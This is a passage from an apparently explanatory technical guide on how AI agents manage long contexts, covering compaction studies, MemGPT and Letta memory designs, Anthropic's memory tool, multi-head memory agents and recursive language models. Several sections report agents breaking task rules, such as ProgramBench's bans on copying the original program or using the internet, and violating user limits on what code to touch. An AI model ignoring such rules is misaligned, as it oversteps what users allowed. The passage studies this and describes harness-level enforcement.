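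### A list of 15,000 web addresses

An approximate record works better if the agent only has to check one item at a time. The standard tool is the Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the software runs its text through several hash functions, each of which returns a random-looking but repeatable position in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, it looks at the same positions. If any of the bits is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits.

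For N items and a false-match rate of ε, a Bloom filter needs about

1.44 × N × log₂(1/ε) bits.

With 15,000 items and a rate of 1 per cent, that is 1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64, or about 143,500 bits (18 kilobytes). At that rate, any method that never misses an item needs at least about 12.5 kilobytes. The web addresses in Tirmazi and colleagues' experiment take up about 910 kilobytes, or 500,000 tokens.

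The experiment tested how close Anthropic's compaction service comes to this standard. The researchers put 15,000 web addresses from a data set of malicious and ordinary sites into the context of Claude Opus 4.8. In the compaction prompt, they told the model that it would only have to answer whether a given address was on the list, and asked it to use whatever representation worked best. After compaction, they asked it 200 questions, half of them about addresses on the list. They ran the test three times with different samples.

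The summaries came to about 14 kilobits (1,800 characters), roughly a tenth of the size needed for a 1 per cent error rate. The fair comparison is therefore with a Bloom filter of the same size. The table gives that filter's expected error and the theoretical minimum, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Size (kilobits) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary from Anthropic's service | 14 | 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 |
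| Bloom filter of the same size | 14 | about 32 |
| Theoretical minimum at that size | 14 | about 26 |
| Guessing | 0 | 50 |
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280 | 2 |

In the control, shown in the last row, the same model had the full list in its context and answered almost perfectly, so compaction caused the errors. The model described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal, and stated that it could not store them all. In one run it then answered "no" to nearly everything and missed 97 per cent of the addresses on the list.

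Tirmazi and colleagues point out that this result comes from one service, one model and an unusual task. A model is unlikely to be able to calculate thousands of hash values while writing a summary. But agents do build up long, exact lists, such as files already checked or customers already contacted. If the agent writes such a list to a file, a line of code can check it without error.

### Resuming from a tenth of the history

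A summary that fails a memory test might still be good enough for an agent to finish its task. In November 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *CompAct-Bench* on 200 tasks: 79 hard web-research questions, 96 software bugs and 25 office tasks with files and tools. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in all three screening runs, and used one successful run of each as a reference.

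Each reference run was cut once, after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its steps. One of twelve models then shortened everything before the cut to 10 per cent of its length in characters, with up to 30 attempts to reach that length. The original task instructions were kept word for word and did not count towards the 10 per cent. The same agent, with its files as they stood at the cut, continued from the summary three times. It was allowed only as many steps as the reference run had taken after the cut.

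On average, the agent finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks. The best summariser was Claude Opus 5, with 68.5 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 65.5. The weakest was Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, with 46.0. Average success across the twelve models was 43 per cent on the research tasks, 74 on coding and 32 on office work.

The fall from 100 per cent overstates the damage. The agent had solved every task three times, but not necessarily in as few steps as the reference run, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often an agent with its full history succeeds under the same step limit. Over 90 per cent of the failures in each group came from running out of steps. A research run that lasted 32 steps and was cut at 75 per cent had eight steps left, so an agent that had to repeat three searches could fail even though it was on the right track.

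Research got harder at later cuts, while coding got easier:

| Tasks finished (%) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, with summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Research, no history at all | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Coding, with summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Coding, no history, files as edited so far | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, no history, files as at the start | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |

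The difference is in where the agent stores its progress. A research agent's candidates, rejected leads and evidence exist only in its history, because its searches don't change the web. By the late cut, the summary has more to preserve, and the agent has fewer steps left to find anything missing. A coding agent saves its progress in the files. It had already made an edit in 30 per cent of the tasks cut early and 88 per cent of those cut late. At the late cut, it fixed 72 per cent of the bugs without its history, because it could read its own changes. At the early cut, it did no better with a summary than with no history.

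Each column covers a different set of about 30 tasks per group, matched by length, so small differences between columns mean little. The opposite trends for coding and research are more reliable, because all twelve summarisers did best on coding at the late cut and eleven did worse on research at the late cut than at the early one.

Chen and colleagues also had a model list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and check the summaries for those items. The summaries preserved 69 per cent of the items, left out 25 per cent and distorted 6 per cent. Among failed runs, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out an important fact. Runs that failed before the step limit more often involved a summary that presented an unconfirmed guess as settled.

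### Long runs with room to recover

Salle and colleagues reached a milder conclusion a month earlier. They ran four models in OpenCode on hours-long jobs: reproducing the results of research papers (PaperBench), rebuilding programs (ProgramBench), and improving a small language model through further training (PostTrainBench). They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, while at the highest, each averaged at most two compactions.

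The compaction threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 38 per cent on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 60 per cent at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Newer models may write better summaries, or may have been trained more on continuing from one. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted, so its results are little evidence either way. The results on PostTrainBench varied too much to show an effect.

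The team then compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. The table gives PaperBench scores where the change was large.

| PaperBench score (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model summarises its own history | (baseline) | 59 | 38 |
| Old tool results cleared as well | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Full history also saved to a file | no clear change | no clear change | 24 |
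| Old reasoning removed before summarising | no clear change | 43 | no clear change |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | no clear change | 43 | 18 |

No method clearly beat the plain summary on any of the three benchmarks, but the experiment, with three papers and two runs of each, was too small to reliably detect differences of a few points. Saving the full history to a file should in principle make compaction lossless, but it didn't help, probably because an agent has no sign that something is missing from its summary and so has no particular reason to open the file. A cheaper summariser was safe for Opus 4.6 but not for the two OpenAI models, so a builder should test the cheaper summariser with the model that will do the work.

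### Losing the instructions

Summarising can also drop task rules, a loss that the scores don't show. The ProgramBench instructions contain three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. In this set-up, the summary replaces the task instructions as well as the history, so the rules stay in context only if the model repeats them in the summary. The summarising prompt includes an instruction to list constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

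A rule left out of one summary cannot return in later ones, but part of the rise in lost rules is probably due to the mix of runs, because the model that loses the most rules also compacts most often. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. A model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and a second step checked whether the summary kept them. The summaries kept 81 per cent overall. They lost 6.2 per cent of requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of limits on what to touch, like the rule about the refund code. With a second judge, from another company, the measured loss was higher overall (24.5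 per cent), but the contrast between types was the same.

Salle and colleagues think that models keep what they need to continue the task, and can lose rules because these are needed only to continue it correctly. In an earlier test they cite, which used mostly smaller models, constraints such as not deleting emails without confirmation survived about 17 per cent of the time.

It is less certain that agents break rules more often when a summary drops them. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6 per cent of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3 per cent where it had kept it. In the real sessions, they violated 29 per cent of dropped instructions that later became relevant and 19 per cent of preserved ones. Both differences could easily be chance. Compaction also can't explain most of Opus 4.6's violations, because in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke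 a rule on the two main tasks, it did so before the first summary.

### Why the two studies differ

| | CompAct-Bench | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| History at compaction (tokens) | 2,300 to 90,000 on average | 160,000 to 380,000 |
| Length of summary | 10% of the history | Chosen by the model |
| Steps allowed afterwards | As many as the reference run took | As many as fit in 6 to 10 hours |
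| Where progress is stored | Files, except in research tasks | Files |
| Task instructions | Kept word for word | Kept only if the summary repeats them |

The retention ratio probably matters most for short histories. At the early coding cut, keeping 10 per cent left about 230 tokens, or half a page, for everything the agent had learned. But 10 per cent of a 160,000-token history would be 40 pages, and a model that chooses its own summary length may well write less. So the ratio alone doesn't make CompAct-Bench the harsher test. Neither study measured how success changes with the ratio.

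The step limit probably explains more. An agent with hours to spare can recover lost information by reopening files and repeating a failed test, so the loss only slows it down. CompAct-Bench counts the same recovery as a failure if it takes too many steps. This measures efficiency, which matters to anyone paying by the token, but an agent that fails this way might still have finished with more steps.

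Progress saved on disk explains the contrast between research and coding, but not why success was lowest on the office tasks, where files also persisted. Those tasks had the longest runs, about 58 steps, and almost 98 per cent of their failures came from reaching the step limit. There were only 25 office tasks, so their average is rough.

Both studies may also make compaction look safer than it is when a user gives instructions along the way. CompAct-Bench protects the task instructions, and none of Salle and colleagues' three benchmarks has a user who changes the request halfway through. Compaction is likely to do little harm to an agent that edits files under a fixed specification, but more to one that does long research or takes frequent corrections from a user.

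### Checking a summary against the next steps

A harness can test a summary before relying on it. Slipstream (Chen, Pan and colleagues) lets the agent continue with its full history while a second call writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps, which show what it needed. A judge model checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If not, the harness repairs the summary before switching to it.

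Small errors in a summary can make an agent fail. In one research run, the agent had partly confirmed a candidate called Tom and had not yet checked two others. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom, who was the right answer. In a coding run, the user wanted calls to a function removed from one file and kept in another. The summary recorded this as removing them everywhere, and the agent broke the program. About nine in ten failures were omissions like the one in the research run.

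The check raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on software bugs and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web research. Writing the summary in parallel without the check gave about the same accuracy as ordinary compaction, so most of the gain came from the check. The method also cut running time by 11 to 40 per cent, because the agent no longer waited for each summary. The tests used two fairly small models and compaction thresholds as low as 4,000 tokens, so stronger models that compact less often may gain less. The check covers only the next few steps, so it would not catch a missing rule about the refund code if the agent didn't touch that code until an hour later.

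### What to keep outside the summary

Pinned text is text that the harness copies into every new history word for word, so no summary can lose it. A builder should pin these:

- **The original request, with its rules.** CompAct-Bench does this, and it would have prevented the loss of the ProgramBench rules.
- **Later instructions from the user**, especially about how to work and what to leave alone, in order and with dates so that a newer one can override an older one. Two hundred messages of 50 tokens come to 10,000 tokens, which cost a fifth of a cent per call from Fable 5.2's cache. In IFCMemoryBench, the agent also did better with only the users' messages than with its own earlier answers added.
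- **The location of the agent's working files and of the full history.** Because agents may not open a saved history unprompted, the harness can tell the agent to search it at set points, such as before a final answer or an action it can't undo.

Pinned text should come before the summary. The harness should add new instructions to the pinned text only during a compaction, when it has to rebuild that part of the cache anyway. Until then, the new instructions are still in the history.

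Larger records belong in files, and exact lists and figures should go in files that code can search. A research agent can keep a list of candidates, each marked as confirmed, rejected or unchecked, with a link to the evidence. This list plays a similar role to a coding agent's edited files, and it prevents a guess from being treated as a fact after the history is shortened.

Some rules are important enough to enforce in the harness instead of relying on text, even pinned text. The harness can block any edit to the refund folder and withhold the database password until the user approves the change. This protects the shop even when the agent has the rule in its context and ignores it, as Opus 4.6 did in most of the runs where it broke a rule.

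## Letting the model manage its own memory

Most of the harnesses described so far shorten an agent's history at a fixed threshold, whatever the history contains. A builder can instead tell the model that its context window is limited, let it decide what to keep there, and give it functions for saving and searching text. MemGPT, published in 2023, is the best-known design of this kind.

### The parts of MemGPT

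Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) modelled MemGPT on an operating system's virtual memory. The context window acts as physical memory, and two databases, recall storage and archival storage, act as the disk.

| Part | In the window? | What it holds | How text gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Yes | Rules and descriptions of the functions | The builder writes them, and the model can't change them |
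| Working context | Yes | Key facts about the user and the agent's persona | The model calls a function |
| Message queue | Yes | Recent messages, warnings and function results, with a summary of older messages at the front | The software adds each item |
| Recall storage | No | Every message, word for word | The software adds each message |
| Archival storage | No | Text of any length, such as documents | The model calls a function, or the builder loads it |

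The working context has a fixed size and appears in every model call, like the profile file in InMind. Recall storage is a complete transcript because saving a message doesn't depend on the model.

The model manages the rest by calling functions. Letta's *MemGPT agents (legacy)* lists the main ones, which add or replace text in the working context, search the transcript, and write to or search archival storage. The model must also call a function to send the user a message. MemGPT checks each call, runs it and adds the result to the queue. The result may be an error, for example if the model tries to add text to a full working context. MemGPT returns search results a page at a time so that one search can't overflow the window.

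In MemGPT, the model normally stops after a function call until the next event, which may be a message, an alert that the user has logged in or uploaded a file, or a timer. To continue without waiting, the model sets a flag named request_heartbeat in the call. MemGPT then runs the function and immediately calls the model again with the result.

Suppose the user who lived in Lisbon writes, "I moved to Oslo two weeks ago." The model calls a function to replace "lives in Lisbon" with "lives in Oslo" in the working context, and sets the flag. MemGPT makes the change and calls the model again, and the model replies without setting the flag. If the model had not set the flag on the first call, the user would have had no answer until something else triggered the agent. The working context no longer mentions Lisbon, but the January message is still in recall storage, so the agent can search for it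 if the user asks about May.

### A conversation in 8,192 tokens

The standard GPT-4 of 2023 had a window of 8,192 tokens. Packer and colleagues estimate about 1,000 tokens for the fixed text and 50 for an average message. With those figures, and assuming summaries of 300 tokens, a long conversation goes like this:

1. At the 95th message, the input passes 70 per cent of the window, or about 5,700 tokens. The software adds a warning to the queue that it will soon remove messages.
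2. The model has about 49 more messages in which to copy important facts to the working context or archival storage.
3. At the 144th message, the window is full. The software removes the oldest messages until it has freed half the window, which takes about 82 messages.
4. The model summarises the removed messages, and the summary goes to the front of the queue. The window now holds about 4,400 tokens, including the latest 62 messages word for word.
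5. The next warning comes 27 messages later, and the next eviction 76 messages later. The new summary draws on the old summary and the newly removed messages, so the first 82 messages have now been through two rounds of compression.

A real conversation would reach these thresholds sooner, because warnings, function calls and their results also go into the queue. Both are configurable, and a builder would set the upper one below 100 per cent to leave room for the model's reply.

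Suppose the user mentioned the bakery below the Lisbon flat in the tenth message. If the model saved the name to the working context, it can still see the name. If it didn't, and the summary left the name out, the model can recover it only by searching the transcript. Any messages it finds go to the back of the queue and take up room, so the next eviction comes sooner.

### Where the comparison with virtual memory fails

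An operating system gets a signal whenever a program needs a page that is missing from memory, but MemGPT gets no equivalent signal when it needs information outside its context window. If the user asks for the name of that bakery, the model will probably search. But if the user asks for a breakfast place like the one near the old flat, the model can produce a plausible answer from the summary without searching. It has to infer that the transcript may hold something useful and then choose search terms that will find it.

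The two systems also differ in what they remove. As Lin and colleagues explain, programs tend to reuse data they used recently, a pattern called temporal locality, so computers can safely move data that has gone unused for a while to slower storage. MemGPT's queue removes the oldest messages first. In a conversation, a message's age is a poor guide to whether it will be needed later, since a user may mention an allergy once and need the agent to remember it for years. MemGPT therefore depends on the model to move such facts into the working context before the queue removes them.

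Letta, the company that grew out of the MemGPT project, tested how well models judge when to search. One task put facts about fictional people in archival storage and asked questions that the model could answer only by searching. Another put the facts in the context window and deducted points for searching. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did consistently well on these and related tasks. Some models that were good at searching the archive, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, also searched when they already had the answer. The archive task is easier than real use in one respect, because a question about an unknown person gives the model an obvious reason to search, whereas a request for a breakfast place does not.

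### The experiments of 2023

Packer and colleagues' main test of MemGPT used conversations in which pairs of people had played fixed characters over five sessions. For each conversation, another model wrote a question that could be answered only by remembering the details, such as what a friend had bought in Hawaii. MemGPT could search the full transcript, while the comparison models had only a summary of the earlier sessions. Rasmussen and colleagues, who develop the competing product Zep, later ran the same test with the full conversation in the context window.

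| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only (Packer and colleagues) | 38.7 | 32.1 | 35.3 | – |
| MemGPT | 66.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 | – |
| Session summaries (Rasmussen and colleagues) | – | – | 78.6 | 88.0 |
| Full conversation | – | – | 94.4 | 98.0 |
| Zep | – | – | 94.8 | 98.2 |

GPT-4's rise in accuracy from 32.1 to 92.5 per cent shows that a model can use search to recover details that a summary has lost. But the conversations would have fitted easily in the GPT-4 window that Packer and colleagues used, since five sessions of a dozen messages come to about 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens a message. With GPT-4 Turbo, reading the whole conversation was one point more accurate than using MemGPT, a gap that could be due to chance on 500 questions.

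The summaries in the original comparison also seem to have been poor, since Rasmussen and colleagues' session summaries scored more than twice as high with the same model. Packer and colleagues told the comparison models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information, but told MemGPT to give its best guess. This difference probably mattered less than the quality of the summaries, because an answer such as "a shell necklace" is hard to guess.

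Rasmussen and colleagues criticise the test because every question asks for a single fact and some are ambiguous, such as one about a "weird hobby" that nobody in the conversation had called weird. They also tried to run MemGPT on the much longer conversations of LongMemEval, but the software couldn't import existing histories, and loading the messages into archival storage instead didn't produce usable answers.

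In a second conversational test, the agent wrote an opening message for a new session. Openers from MemGPT with GPT-4 scored 0.868 for similarity to the facts in the user's persona description, compared with 0.800 for openers written by people. Openers score higher on this measure when they mention more personal facts, and MemGPT's were longer. OP-Bench has since shown that needless personal references can make answers worse.

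The document test gave the agent an archive of Wikipedia passages and 50 questions. Without MemGPT, the models received the top results of one embedding search, so they could not answer if those results lacked the right passage, which often ranked below the first dozen. MemGPT could page through the ranking until it reached the passage, but it often stopped well before the end. The model can't tell from a page of irrelevant results whether the answer is on the next page or nowhere in the archive.

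The last test required chained lookups in 140 key-value pairs of long random codes, about 8,000 tokens in all. Some values were also keys to other pairs, so the model might have to look up a code and then look up the result, up to four times. GPT-3.5 scored zero as soon as one further lookup was needed, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored zero by the third. MemGPT with GPT-4 stayed accurate throughout. MemGPT with GPT-4 Turbo began to fail when two further lookups were needed, because it made too few. GPT-4 Turbo had done better than GPT-4 without MemGPT, so the stronger model was not necessarily the better memory controller.

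Paging worked much better here than on the documents, probably because the model could work out from the codes what to search for next and when to stop, which it couldn't do from the documents. Each value is the exact search term for the next step, and a code that appears in only one pair must be the end of the chain.

### From MemGPT's functions to files

MemGPT used functions for everything because models in 2023 had no built-in way to reason before acting or to continue after a tool call. It made the model write its reasoning into each function call and set a flag to request another turn. According to Letta's account of its redesign, neither was needed once developers trained models to reason, use several tools in a row and stop when finished. Letta's newer agents drop the flag and the function for sending messages, and the model writes its reply directly.

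Letta reports that this significantly improved results with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it gives no figures. One drawback it lists is that developers can no longer read and edit the reasoning or pass it to a different model, since the large providers show only a summary of it. Another is that agents that wake on a timer need special instructions, because they no longer have the heartbeat to indicate why they are running. Letta's *Legacy agent architectures* now lists the original MemGPT agent as deprecated and its replacement as legacy.

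The memory functions also changed. Letta's *MemFS* describes the current design, in which an agent's memory is a folder of text files that it edits with ordinary file tools. Files at the top of the folder go into the model's input on every turn, like the old working context. Files in subfolders stay out until the agent opens them, but an index that is always in view lists the subfolders. The index resembles a page table in that it lets the model see what it isn't currently reading. It only helps if the names and descriptions are good, since the model can't tell from the name "project-notes" that a file mentions a bakery.

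By default, the agent searches the folder by keyword, without an embedding index. Search by meaning is optional, and search over past conversations is a separate feature. Git, a version-control program, records every change, so a builder can see when a fact entered the memory and undo a bad edit.

Letta has also moved some of the work from the agent that talks to the user to a second agent, which can review recent conversations in the background and write useful lessons to the files. According to Letta, a builder can have it run after a set number of user messages or whenever the harness compacts the window. The main agent therefore no longer has to interrupt a task to save things, as it did after MemGPT's warning. Letta also has a clean-up routine that splits long files, merges duplicates and aims for 15 to 25 focused files. Each clean-up rewrites the notes and could lose details, but it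 makes a backup first.

### Anthropic's memory tool and project files

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a similar approach for developers who build their own agents. Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory folder, and the developer's application carries out each request and decides where to store the files. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction telling the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else, record its progress as it works, and assume its context window could be reset at any moment.

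The instruction to look first partly makes up for the missing page fault. The model sees the list of files at the start of every task, so it doesn't have to infer that something is missing. It still has to choose which files to open, and it may not look again if the subject changes later in the task.

For software projects that last several sessions, Anthropic recommends setting up the memory files before work begins. The first session creates a progress log and a feature checklist, and records the location of any startup script. Each later session begins by reading these files and ends by updating the log. The agent ticks off a feature only after testing it, so that the next session doesn't build on unfinished work. Anthropic also suggests using the tool alongside compaction, so that essential facts are saved to disk before the context is summarised.

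The application has to limit file sizes and reject requests for files outside the memory folder. Anthropic also advises deleting files that nobody has opened for a long time. This saves space, but it could delete a record of an allergy for the same reason that MemoryOS does, so a builder should exempt files whose loss would be dangerous.

Claude Code separates the memory that people write from the memory that the model writes. Teams record things such as build commands and naming conventions in a project file, CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic recommends keeping under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. The model keeps its own notes on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes into each session, the same limits as the InMind profile, so the order of the notes matters. Neither file is binding on the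 model, and Anthropic tells users who need to block an action to do so in the harness.

Several agents hosted by Anthropic can share a memory store. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a company can give every agent read-only access to a common store and give each user a private store that agents can write to. A log records which agent and session produced each memory, so a developer can trace a false memory to its source and restore an earlier version.

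### Training a model to rewrite its notes

All these designs rely on a general-purpose model following instructions about memory. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to manage memory. The model attempts many tasks, and the training software scores the results and adjusts the model's weights to make the actions from successful attempts more likely. Du describes one such system, Agentic Memory, which trains a model in three stages to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard records.

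MemAgent, which Yu, Chen and colleagues presented in 2026, gives the model only one thing to do. It reads a long text in segments and rewrites a fixed-size memory after each one. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, write the loop as

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, cₜ, q)

Here q is the question, cₜ is segment number t, mₜ₋₁ is the memory after the previous segment, and f is the model. After the last segment, the model answers using only the question and the final memory. MEM1, by Zhou, Qu and colleagues, is a similar method for agents on long tasks that combines the memory with the model's reasoning.

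With this loop, the model doesn't have to decide when to search, because it reads everything. It also has the question from the start, so it can leave out unrelated text, which isn't safe in a compaction summary. But it must reread the whole text for each new question. With segments of 5,000 tokens, a text of 896,000 tokens takes 180 steps. In Li and colleagues' tests, this took nearly four minutes per question on one graphics processor that was handling four questions at once.

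### Capture and retention

Accuracy falls as the text gets longer, and Li and colleagues investigated why. A wrong answer can mean that the model never wrote the needed fact down, or that it wrote the fact down and later lost it. They therefore defined two rates:

- **Capture** is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears in the memory after at least one step.
- **Retention** is the share of those captured answers that are still in the final memory.

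The model's accuracy is roughly the share of answers it captures in memory multiplied by the share of those it keeps, because it can answer only from the final memory. If it captures 70 per cent of answers and keeps half of them, it should get about 35 per cent right.

Li and colleagues tested MemAgent's loop with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model that they prompted but did not train for the task. They used 128 multi-hop questions at each text length, from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. Capture stayed about the same at every length, but retention fell to 26.5 per cent at the longest, and accuracy fell from 62.2 to 21.6 per cent. Forgetting therefore accounts for almost all of the decline in accuracy.

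A small risk at each step can add up to a large loss. Suppose every rewrite has a 2 per cent chance of dropping a captured answer, and the answer is equally likely to be in any of the 180 segments. About 27 per cent of answers would reach the end. The same risk would give 47 per cent over 90 segments, close to the measured 46. At 112,000 tokens it would give 81 per cent, but the measured figure was 58, so the real risk is not constant.

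A larger memory limit would probably not have helped the model keep more facts. The memory could hold 4,096 tokens, but the model wrote only about 100 per step on average, judging by its total output. It mostly lost facts by writing a short new version of the memory that left them out.

The measure has a weakness, because it counts an answer as captured whenever the right words appear in the memory. In one case, the answer to "Where is Mary?" was the hallway. The model wrote in its memory that the text mentioned Mary moving to the hallway, but added that this was probably about somebody else, and removed the note four steps later. The analysis counts this as forgetting, though the memory had never recorded the hallway as Mary's location. Li and colleagues don't report how common such cases are.

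### Several memories, rewritten one at a time

Li and colleagues' remedy is to divide the memory into separate blocks, called heads, and let the model rewrite only one at each step. The model still sees all the heads, but the software copies the others forward unchanged. The main version has four heads of 1,024 tokens each, so the total space is the same as before. The software always picks the head that has gone longest without an update. Over 180 steps, the model rewrites each head 45 times, and after each rewrite the head stays unchanged for the next three steps.

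| Text length (tokens) | 7K | 112K | 448K | 896K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model alone (%) | 68.8 | 46.9 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy, one memory (%) | 62.2 | 42.2 | 33.3 | 21.6 |
| Accuracy, four heads (%) | 66.9 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Retention, one memory (%) | – | 57.9 | 46.2 | 26.5 |
| Retention, four heads (%) | over 99 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 74.0 |

With four heads, accuracy hardly changed between 112,000 and 896,000 tokens, and the longest texts took only 6 per cent more time. On BABILong, a set of reasoning tasks hidden in long texts, four heads scored 41.4 per cent at a million tokens. One memory scored 25.3 per cent, no better than the model alone, which scored 27.3 per cent. The model alone does badly on the longest texts partly because they don't fit in its window.

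Part of the gain comes from the model copying information between heads. In one BABILong case, the question was what the bathroom is south of, and the answer was the office. With a single memory, the model had the answer from step 74 on but lost it in the last few steps. With four heads, it also wrote the answer into the other heads as it updated them, without being instructed to, so several copies reached the end.

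Most of the improvement appears with just two heads. When Li and colleagues kept the total space at 4,096 tokens and varied the number of heads, the results at 896,000 tokens were:

| Heads | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (%) | 26.5 | 80.7 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 96.3 |
| Accuracy (%) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 51.6 |

With sixteen heads, the model kept nearly everything but answered no more questions correctly than with eight, so it was probably capturing fewer answers or failing to use some it had kept. Li and colleagues suggest that very small heads hold too little. The test had only 128 questions, so the accuracy differences between two and sixteen heads could be due to chance.

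How much an agent forgets depends on the model as well as the design of the memory. With a single memory at 896,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct retained 78.0 per cent of captured answers, and four heads raised this only to 81.9 per cent. The larger gpt-oss-120b retained 35.7 per cent with one memory and 68.9 per cent with four heads. A builder should therefore measure retention with the intended model before adding heads.

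A version of MemAgent trained with reinforcement learning also lost less accuracy on long texts than the prompted one. The four heads recovered a large part of that gain without training, which is useful when a builder can't change the model's weights. Li and colleagues did not combine the two methods. Their models are also all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may forget less in either design.

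They also tested whether the model should choose which head to rewrite. When it chose and wrote in a single step, retention at 896,000 tokens was 54.1 per cent, and accuracy was 33.6 per cent, 16 points lower than with the fixed rule. When it chose in a separate step, by looking for the head most similar to the new segment, accuracy was 45.3 per cent, against 49.7 for the fixed rule, a gap that could be chance. The separate step required an extra model call each time and did not improve accuracy over the fixed rule.

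An agent that keeps its notes in files could get similar protection if the harness let it edit only one file at a time, although none of these studies tested this. The harness could also refuse any edit that deletes a pinned fact, so that keeping the fact wouldn't depend on the model.

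## Reading long evidence through code and recursive calls

MemAgent reads the whole text in fixed segments, whatever the question. A model that can write programs can instead use code to search the text, split it or count things in it, while the harness keeps the text outside the context window in a file or a program variable. In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, the code can also call a language model on any piece of the text.

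### The algorithm

1. The harness stores the text in a variable, in a Python session that keeps its variables from one step to the next. It adds a function that sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply.
2. The main model receives the question, the text's length, a short prefix of the text, and a note on how to reach the rest.
3. The model writes code and the harness runs it. The code might print a sample, search for a word, or cut the text into slices and call a model on each one inside a loop, storing the replies in variables.
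4. The harness adds the code to the main model's history, along with the length and first part of whatever the code printed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code puts a value in a variable named Final, which the harness returns as the answer.

The main model's history grows slowly because long results stay in variables. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens has room for about 136 turns, and any of those turns can launch thousands of calls. The code can also assemble an answer longer than a model could write in one reply, as in one run that produced a list of 10,731 pairs of users.

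The maximum recursion depth sets what the code can call. At depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, which reads the slice it is given and replies. At depth 2 or more, the called model gets its own Python session and can make further calls.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a way to compare this with the other designs. An observation function Π takes everything written so far, x, and returns the part that the model reads at the next step. It must satisfy Π(Π(x)) = Π(x), so applying it again changes nothing. In a recursive model, Π returns only the text of the call now running, and when that call ends, its parent receives only the answer. Retrieval, compaction and sliding windows are other choices of Π.

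### Counting entries in a million-token log

Suppose the online shop has a log of 20,000 customer messages, one per line, at 50 tokens each. Someone asks how many complain about late delivery. The messages have no labels, and customers describe the problem in many ways, so a keyword search would miss some complaints. The log is a million tokens long, which fills the largest windows and leaves no room for an answer.

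A recursive model at depth 1 can split the log into twenty slices, each containing 1,000 messages, or 50,000 tokens. The figures below for the main model are assumptions.

| Step | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens returned to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model prints a few lines to see the format | 1 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Main model writes the loop | 1 | 4,000 | – |
| Smaller model labels each message in each slice | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
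| Main model reads the total and answers | 1 | 4,500 | – |

Each of the twenty replies lists 1,000 message numbers and their labels in about 5,000 tokens. Code stores all the replies, about 100,000 tokens, in a variable and counts the labels, so the main model sees only the totals. If the smaller model returned only a count, it would have to tally 1,000 labels itself, which Bertsch and colleagues found models do badly. At GPT-5-mini's price of 25 cents per million input tokens, reading the slices costs 25 cents.

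Many agents can hand subtasks to other agents, but the main model has to write out each request as a separate action. In this example, it would write twenty requests, and the replies would add 100,000 tokens to its history. If the requests had to contain the text, the model would also have to copy out the log. This is manageable for twenty calls but not for 5,000, whereas code can make either number of calls in the same few lines.

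Errors in the slices carry through to the total and don't simply cancel out. Suppose 4,000 messages are about late delivery, and the smaller model mislabels 3 per cent of messages of both kinds. It misses 120 complaints and wrongly adds 480 of the other 16,000 messages, so the code reports 4,360, which is 9 per cent too high. Chance would move that figure by only about 50 either way, so a second run would give nearly the same wrong total. The relative error is much larger for rare categories. If only 200 messages were about late delivery, the same error rate would give a total of 788. A stronger model could recheck only the 4,360 messages labelled as late, which come to 218,000 tokens, or $1.74 at Fable 5.2's price.

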